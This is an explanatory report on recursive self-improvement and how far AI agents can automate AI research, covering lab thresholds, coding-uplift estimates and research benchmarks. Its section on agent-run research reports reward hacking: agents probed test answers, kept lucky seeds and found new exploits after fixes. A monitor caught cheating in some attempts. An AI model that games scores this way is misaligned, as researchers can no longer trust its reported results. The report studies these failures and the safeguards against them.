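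- Level 1: the AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: the AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- Levels 3 and 4: the AI takes over decisions about what it learns next and how it adapts after release.
- Level 5: the AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases. Reaching that level therefore does not show that a company could do without its researchers, or how fast or cheaply the AI works.

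The researchers also classified 491 papers by level. About three quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, while 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5, the highest, where an AI redesigns its own improvement process. Sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem despite this work, so that ability is evidently not enough for self-sustaining progress.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions may have different answers, because agents with wide access to a company's training systems could be dangerous even if their work did nothing to speed up the next round of AI development.

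A sharp boundary may be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to unfold through compounding improvements in models, tools, orchestration (the coordination of many agents) and the architectures that connect them, so no single upgrade need mark the change. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also notes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what form it should take.

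Two works from late 2026 distinguish improvements by what happens to them after the AI makes them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) separates task-local optimisation and persistent system improvement from recursive self-improvement. An agent that rewrites a program until it passes its tests has improved only that program. If the agent saves a better debugging method for later use, the gain persists. In recursive self-improvement, the AI also gets better at finding improvements and passes that ability on to later generations.

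*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines RSI by whether improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. People, agents and automated evaluators can form this loop together, so it does not require a single AI that rewrites itself. More participation by AI is not sufficient evidence that the process is sustained, and a better component may not improve the system's general ability to do research.

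This threshold seems the right place to separate routine development from RSI, but it is weaker than the feedback condition. Each cycle could contribute to the next, but too little to offset the growing difficulty of research.

### Hard cases

The choice between these definitions matters most when ability, replacement and speed do not occur together. One lab might have a superhuman coder that doubles its pace of progress while people still choose every experiment. A second might have an AI that could do every researcher's work better than the best people, but hardly use it because it would cost twenty times as much as the staff. A third might have replaced all its researchers with affordable AI, while each software improvement now takes longer than the one before.

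| Threshold | Pace doubles, people choose every experiment | AI could replace everyone but costs too much | AI replaces everyone, progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Full automation of AI research | No | In principle | Yes |
| Anthropic, by replacement | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, by speed | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely | No | Not once the slowdown is apparent |
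| OpenAI, High | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably | No | Only if the pace is well above historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | No | Yes |
| Feedback condition | Unknown | No | No |

The lab where people choose every experiment would be at Level 1 of the Chinese researchers' ladder if the AI only carried out their designs. Its progress might still be self-sustaining, since Burtsev's condition does not require people to stop taking part. Or the doubled pace might be a one-off gain from faster programming, after which the choice of experiments becomes the bottleneck. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know whether the next model was likely to help more than this one did.

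Whether the expensive AI meets a definition depends almost entirely on whether the definition includes cost. OpenAI's wording does not, so the company would have to treat the model as Critical even if nobody could afford to use it. This could provide a useful warning, because an AI that costs twenty times as much as the staff needs to become only four times cheaper to meet Anthropic's condition. But an AI that is rarely run adds little to the next round of research, so a definition that ignores cost can put the transition too early.

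The lab with slowing progress meets every replacement threshold and may meet some speed thresholds. For example, a company going through Eth and Davidson's "fizzle" would have superhuman coders, no need for human researchers and, at first, very rapid progress, but it would still fail the feedback condition.

Anthropic's requirement that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration comes closest to stating that condition. It excludes a single jump to a faster but steady pace. But it does not hold the numbers of chips and people fixed, so a company could satisfy it with feedback too weak to sustain itself, as long as new chips kept adding to the acceleration. The requirement also applies only to companies that meet the threshold through speed. A company that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost would meet Anthropic's threshold whether progress was speeding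 up or slowing down.

Progress could also become self-sustaining before a lab met any of these thresholds. If Burtsev's R had only just passed 1, the lab's AI might still be worse than its best engineers, its researchers would still have their jobs, and its pace of progress would look fairly normal.

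## Superhuman coding

AI has taken over programming faster than the rest of AI research. The argument that this is the ability that matters most has three premises:

- Much of AI research is programming.
- Programming gives fast, clear feedback, so AI masters it before it masters the rest of research.
- Abundant programming labour frees researchers for their other work, or makes some of that work unnecessary.

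If all three hold, a superhuman coder would speed up the creation of its own successor, which would program better still.

### How much of the research is programming

Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), he assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI. The figure is a guess, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, but programming clearly takes up a lot of the working week.

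But the time researchers spend on a task is a poor measure of how much it limits research. As the extra mathematics example showed, flawless code cannot make a badly chosen experiment useful, and debugging often takes scientific as well as engineering judgement.

### What tests can and cannot check

Programming is well suited to reinforcement learning because a test can often check within seconds whether a program runs and gives the right answer. Anthropic reports that in two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's own tests on its fix.

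Use inside the companies grew just as quickly. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) before February 2025. By that October the share was probably around 50 percent, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged for production use. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure for his own company similar to Anthropic's 80 percent, as *RSI Is the New AGI* notes. These shares don't measure how much work engineers still do to specify and check the code.

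Code can also pass its tests and still be bad. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models and 47 by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 of the human changes, but the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were only badly written, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the bug.

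OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects are also sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix.

METR's result is more a warning about benchmarks than evidence of a limit on AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and unlike human contributors, the models couldn't revise their work after criticism. Many people at Anthropic thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. On open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Another instance of Claude judged success, so this figure deserves some caution.

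When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

The premise about feedback has therefore held up well for writing code that works. It is less certain for qualities that tests do not check, such as whether another engineer can build on the code. Those qualities matter much more for a training system that hundreds of people modify than for a script that a researcher will run once.

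### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI does master programming. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

If a researcher spends 40 of every 100 working hours on code and coding becomes 10 times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4, and the same work takes 64 hours. Output rises by a factor of 100/64, or about 1.56. If coding took no time, the work would still take 60 hours, and output would rise by a factor of only about 1.67.

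AI progress speeds up by less than research labour grows, because it also depends on experiment compute. If progress scales with research labour to the power of 0.4, a 1.56-fold increase in labour from a very large improvement in programming would make AI progress only about 20 percent faster (1.56^0.4 ≈ 1.2).

The hours of work left to people may even grow, because someone has to direct the agents and check their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. In response, employees have also spent time building tools to keep track of the agents.

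### When cheap code changes the experiments

The usual reply is that Amdahl's law assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If code took little effort to write, the team testing extra mathematics in its training data could try thirty mixtures instead of two, provided it had enough chips. It could also build a tool to search every added text for leaked test questions. If the team could easily try every option, it might not need to choose so carefully.

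METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much the choice of task mix can affect estimates of the gain from AI. Using the old mix understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI has sped up, while using the new mix overstates it by counting work that nobody would have done when it took longer. If people choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two estimates.

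If the researcher above does the same mix of work as before, the gain is 1.56. If the researcher still spends 40 hours on code but gets ten times as much of it, all the work would have taken 460 hours without AI, so the gain is 4.6. The value of the work depends on how useful the extra code is. In a common economic model (Cobb-Douglas), where output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, ten times as much code makes the researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

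| Coding speed | Output, same mix of work | AI progress | Output, mix adjusted (Cobb-Douglas) | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 1.20 | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 1.22 | 6.31 | 2.09 |

If the mix of work cannot change, better coding soon adds almost nothing to the next round of research, so coding alone could not make progress self-sustaining. If the mix can change, better coding keeps helping, but the feedback is still weak. The earlier derivation of r assumed that doubling the level of software doubles the research effort. If AI does only the programming, a doubling raises effort by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32, and progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 2.5 (1/0.4). That is well above Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, so an AI that only programmed would probably not be enough.

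Some of the extra code is also worth very little. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is much lower than the time saved suggests. Such tasks can be hard to classify in practice. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so counting them as four years of progress would be a mistake.

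### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic acknowledges this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that the increase still implies a productivity uplift of more than 2x for the company's researchers. If they spend half their time on code, the Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

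Kwa finds that the answer barely depends on that model's assumption about how easily code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work as coding gets faster. Coding would then have to be more than 20 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the hours this freed would raise their output about 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on coding, so a fourfold increase in coding speed would be enough to explain the eightfold increase in code, and their output would rise about 3.1-fold.

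A strict form of Amdahl's law does not fit the data. If coding took half the time and the mix of work could not change, code output could at most double. Kwa gets a lower range, about 2.3 to 2.7, when he assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. His central estimate is 2.5.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth about as much as before, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic may be producing only around 2.5 times as much real code.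 Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

The best evidence against a large uplift comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, and compared adopters of AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

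Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero means the two must be combined in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, while the Cobb-Douglas model has an elasticity of one. Kwa thinks values below 0.5 are implausible at Anthropic. Even at 0.3, coding would have to have become 114 times faster in his model, with researchers spending only 3.5 percent of their time on it.

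These results are hard to reconcile unless lines of code are a bad measure. In the GitHub data, lines rose about six times as much as commits did, and a similar gap at Anthropic would account for most of the eightfold increase. But releases are a poor measure of research output, because an experiment can be valuable even if nobody releases its code. An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 from coding agents seems a reasonable estimate for mid-2026. With an exponent of 0.4, this would make AI progress about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa cites an exponent of 0.55, which would raise the upper figure to about 1.7.

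### Self-reports, transcripts and trials

Employees give higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The median for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had been twice as much. Yet in a February interview quoted in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent. Both estimates could be roughly right, since Amodei seems to have meant something closer to overall acceleration than to individual uplift.

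For less subjective evidence, METR used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once.

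METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift because they leave out the parts of the day when people did not use the agent and include "Cadillac tasks", work that would not have happened without AI. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, such work accounted for almost half the estimated time.

A randomised trial should avoid most of these problems. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This result describes the tools of early 2025, but people still cite it as evidence that AI coding tools don't work.

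METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on completion time.

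The second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed withheld tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR considers the data unreliable and is changing the trial's design. The two trials show that self-reports can be badly wrong, but they are of little use for estimating the uplift in late 2026.

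### Coding by late 2026

AI is now close to the superhuman coder threshold and may have passed it for many kinds of programming. This has changed an engineer's job at Anthropic from writing code to directing and checking agents. Junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on implementation skills.

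AI now takes part in most of the research process, but people are still involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Claude's own ratings for August put it as at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, with none of the work fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

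The overall pace has probably risen too. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "well short" of a doubling and came mainly in engineering. By November, it was telling investors that it might soon meet its doubling threshold. Better coding presumably explains a good part of that change, but it is hard to say how much because the same agents had also become better at running experiments. Faster programming does little to speed up choosing what to build or reviewing what the agents have built.

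## Designing, running and debugging experiments

Autonomous experimentation means taking someone else's research question to a trustworthy result without help. This requires more than coding, because a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer, but it is less demanding than research taste, since someone has already decided that the question is worth the effort.

Designing, running and debugging experiments may be the decisive ability because experiments make up most of the work between an idea and a better model. If agents could do this work alone, a lab could investigate hundreds of questions at once, limited mainly by its chips, and use every useful answer in the next model. The main reason for doubt is that agents have mostly shown this ability on problems with an automatic score, which many research questions lack.

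### Diagnosing a failed run

Suppose researchers ask whether removing low-quality web pages from the training text makes a small model better at answering questions. An agent trains one model on the filtered text and another on the original. Both runs finish without an error message, and the filtered model scores three points lower.

The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, jumped halfway through the filtered run and never fully recovered, so the agent can't yet conclude that filtering does harm. The cause might be an unusual batch of text, an unstable setting, or a machine failure that forced the run to restart at about that point. To find out, the agent repeats that stretch of training without the restart, and the jump disappears. When the run restarted, the code had reloaded the model's weights but not the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment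 to them. The error was silent because nothing crashed and the model kept learning, though less well.

With the error fixed, the filtered model scores half a point better than the other one. This could be luck, since two runs of the same recipe start from different random weights and train on the text in a different order. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/n). With one run of each recipe, the standard error is 0.42 points, almost as large as the gain. With three runs of each, it falls to about 0.24 points, so the gain is about twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

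Suppose the gain survives those extra runs, but the agent then notices that the filtered pages are longer on average. Its code pads short pages with blanks, so the filtered models trained on about 10 percent more real text in the same number of steps, which could explain the improvement. When the agent equalises the amount of text, the gain shrinks to a quarter of a point. It now takes twelve runs of each recipe to reach the same confidence as before, because halving an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

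Agents can do some of this work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an advantage agents have over a search procedure that keeps or drops ideas based only on their scores. If an idea fails because training became unstable, the search may abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent can find the cause in the logs, change the settings and try again. They noticed this while developing their system but have not tested it at full scale.

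The blog post *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* reports that agents asked to re-implement a paper pursued wrong explanations or made false assumptions to get past a failure. Such an assumption can be worse than a crash, because the run then produces a number that looks like a result. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

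### Agents against research engineers

A fair comparison gives people and agents the same task, starting code, chips, time and scoring. Time is hard to equalise because nine agents working for a day use nine days of labour but only one day of elapsed time, and the two measures can favour different sides. An agent can also make dozens of attempts and submit the best, so people must be allowed to do the same, or the agent will win partly by having more chances to be lucky.

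METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, was an early attempt to meet these conditions. It has seven environments, each with a score that anyone attempting the task can check while working:

- make a fine-tuning script run faster;
- write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip;
- repair a language model whose embeddings (its numerical representations of words) someone has scrambled;
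- use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one;
- build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations;
- train the old model GPT-2 to answer questions by reinforcement learning;
- write a harness that helps a model solve programming problems.

Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Most attempts made some progress, and about a quarter matched or beat METR's own strong solutions.

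With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. But agents gained little from extra hours, while people started slowly and kept improving. Such agents can find quick improvements but do poorly on projects that depend on a week of accumulated understanding.

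Those agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now long out of date, as are the first scores on two other well-known tests. MLE-bench (2024) has 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, and the best agent at launch reached medal level in about 17 percent of them. PaperBench (2025) requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent at launch scored 21 percent. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in the field reached 41 percent after 48 hours. OpenAI still included MLE-bench in its safety testing of GPT-5.5, alongside an internal test of research debugging. A newer benchmark, InnovatorBench, has 20 tasks in language-model research, such as filtering data or designing a reward, and requires the agent to produce something that runs.

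By late 2026, humans had largely lost their lead over AI on this kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Those people were not necessarily the best in the world, and a specialist with years of experience on one company's training system would be harder to beat on that system. Still, it would now be hard to argue that AI lacks the technical ability to run and improve a scored experiment.

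METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this largely on the model's performance on a cheaper version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, but also on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

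Agents still mostly work with people, and METR has begun to measure how they perform together under similar conditions. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot study, randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

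In METR's earlier studies, participants could withhold the work on which AI would help most or add "Cadillac tasks". Here the task was fixed, so they could do neither. But the figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a very clear score, and a better model probably helps more on such a task than in research generally.

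### Agents that ran their own research

Wen and colleagues went further, and left agents to work on an open problem for days. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

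The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling was 80, a PGR of 0.23 would put the student at 64.6 and a PGR of 0.97 would put it at 79.4.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared code and findings on a forum. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

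The comparison was very unequal. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. The agents could also invent new methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set. Researchers use a validation set to choose among methods, so it gives an optimistic estimate of how well the winning method performs.

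Some agents exploited the scoring by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. In a mathematics version of the task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. The team had predicted none of these exploits, and when it fixed them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours.

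The best method transferred to mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that the agents had found a real improvement. Another method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to extract the model's own judgements, so a better attempt might succeed. But a method that works only on small models contributes little to the next large one. In Burtsev's terms, operational closure was low, because much of the potential gain was lost before it reached a successor.

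*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a later project with much stronger protections against cheating. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

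The agents never saw the test examples, and they had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result. A monitoring model checked the code against this description. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout. The main score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that fixed two problems completely and left a third untouched would have scored zero.

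For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were repeat runs of an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none became a reported result.

One safeguard was meant to reject methods that made the model less capable, but it was fairly weak because its tests were too small to catch a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Each drop could have been chance, but a drop under all ten looks more like a real side effect. A careful researcher would want to investigate this before using any of the methods in a product.

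Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct comparison.

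A more informative test compared thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea with thirty in which the agents chose where to start. The two groups did about equally well. But in the weak-to-strong project, agents had done much better when each started from a different broad direction, because agents without one crowded into a few familiar approaches. The two projects' results might differ because of the newer model, the shared survey of earlier research that Chen and colleagues gave every agent, or the problem itself.

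Their last experiment comes closest to the AI research loop. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model did much of the real work of making its successor better behaved, but the result does not show that the successor became any better at research.

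### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI introduced its Recursive Self-Improvement index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to combine several research abilities into one score: debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 57.9 percent, up from 41.7 percent for its predecessor GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's Chinese explainer *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). The Decoder reported that Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest of the three, from a fairly vague prompt.

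OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights, or the formula that combines them. As Huxiu points out, 57.9 percent is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close the model is to RSI. The 16.2-point improvement is also hard to interpret. If the index were a plain average of four parts, a 65-point rise in kernel optimisation would produce it without any progress in debugging or running experiments.

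OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models reached High, the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement. The index may still be useful inside OpenAI, where people know what is in it, but outsiders mainly learn from it that a newer model did better than an older one on tasks OpenAI considers relevant.

### Research without a score

The weakness of all these results is that the agent had a score showing whether each attempt had worked, which is often the hardest thing to know in research. In the example of the filtered web pages, the agent had to discover that its first answer was wrong. No score would have gone up when it found the padding problem, and the improvement would have looked smaller afterwards. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks have encouraged talk of imminent RSI while covering only narrow tasks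 with easily verified results.

One alternative is to let reviewers judge a finished paper. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026. One of the three papers the team submitted passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops accept work more readily than the main conferences. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems about right. Peer review is also a noisy measure, since tired or hurried reviewers can miss an unsound experiment.

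*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces a better test, the "shadow evaluation". An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it cannot look up the answer, and the paper's authors grade its work. The first two papers used were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, and the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

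Two cases are very few, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may undervalue a different approach. But these results bear directly on autonomous experimentation because people supplied the questions. The agents failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question or at recognising what their results meant, rather than at choosing a topic or programming.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early results from InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI studies AI but does not build frontier models, so these results are indirect evidence about labs that do. But a similar gap has appeared inside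 OpenAI, whose models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has started to include open-ended research in its assessments. For Mythos 5.1, it used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts such research and writes a report (METR, 2026).

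The best reply to the objection is that people can often turn an open question into one with a measurable score. Much AI research already has natural measures, such as a program's speed or the computation a model needs to reach a given loss. For the rest, researchers could design the measure once and let agents work for days to improve their score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them.

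This reply is persuasive for many engineering problems, but good measures are hard to build. Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised against a single benchmark did not generalise, so they used several from different sources. They also checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Someone has to do this for every new question, because agents can succeed on a poor measure without answering the question.

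Scored research also requires quick trials. Chen and colleagues' five agents tested 150 methods per fault in 48 hours, which is about an hour and a half of one agent's time per method. If each trial had taken two days, they could have tested only five methods. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with faults that appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and large training runs take even longer. In such cases, more agents would help only if the company also had the chips to run more trials at once.

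## Reliability over weeks of work

Agents do best on experiments that take hours, but research projects often last weeks or months, and a mistake in the first week can ruin the work that follows. The case for reliability as the missing ability is that AI can already do most of the separate steps of AI research, and companies still need people mainly to keep long projects on course. OpenAI's agents, for example, need particularly heavy steering on longer tasks. If agents could work for weeks without help, one researcher could oversee far more projects, and more of the agents' work would make it into the next model.

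Human researchers don't go for weeks without mistakes either. Companies get dependable results from error-prone people through tests, reviews, notes and second attempts, and agents can use all of these. If these methods work well enough for agents, AI research may never need an agent that is reliable for weeks.

### Reliability, peak ability and speed

Peak ability is the best an agent can do in many attempts, while reliability is how likely it is to do what it should in any one attempt. An agent that writes a record-breaking kernel once in fifty attempts has high peak ability and low reliability. Low reliability hardly matters for kernels, because the company can time all fifty and keep the fastest. It matters a great deal for an agent that looks after a three-month training run, because nobody can afford fifty of those runs.

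Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: the agent copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, so people know which results to check.
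- Safety: the agent respects its constraints, and does limited damage when it fails to.

They measure these with twelve metrics. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although their average success rates are the same. A lab could learn which tasks to give the first agent. It could never be sure that the second would complete a given task, though retrying could help.

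Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Their overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The paper dates from February 2026, so the finding may not hold for the models of late 2026. It also concerns reliability at tasks in general rather than over long periods. METR's time horizon is the standard measure of how long a task models can complete.

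### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculated time horizons before its November 2026 update. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or used an expert's estimate where it had no reliable timings.

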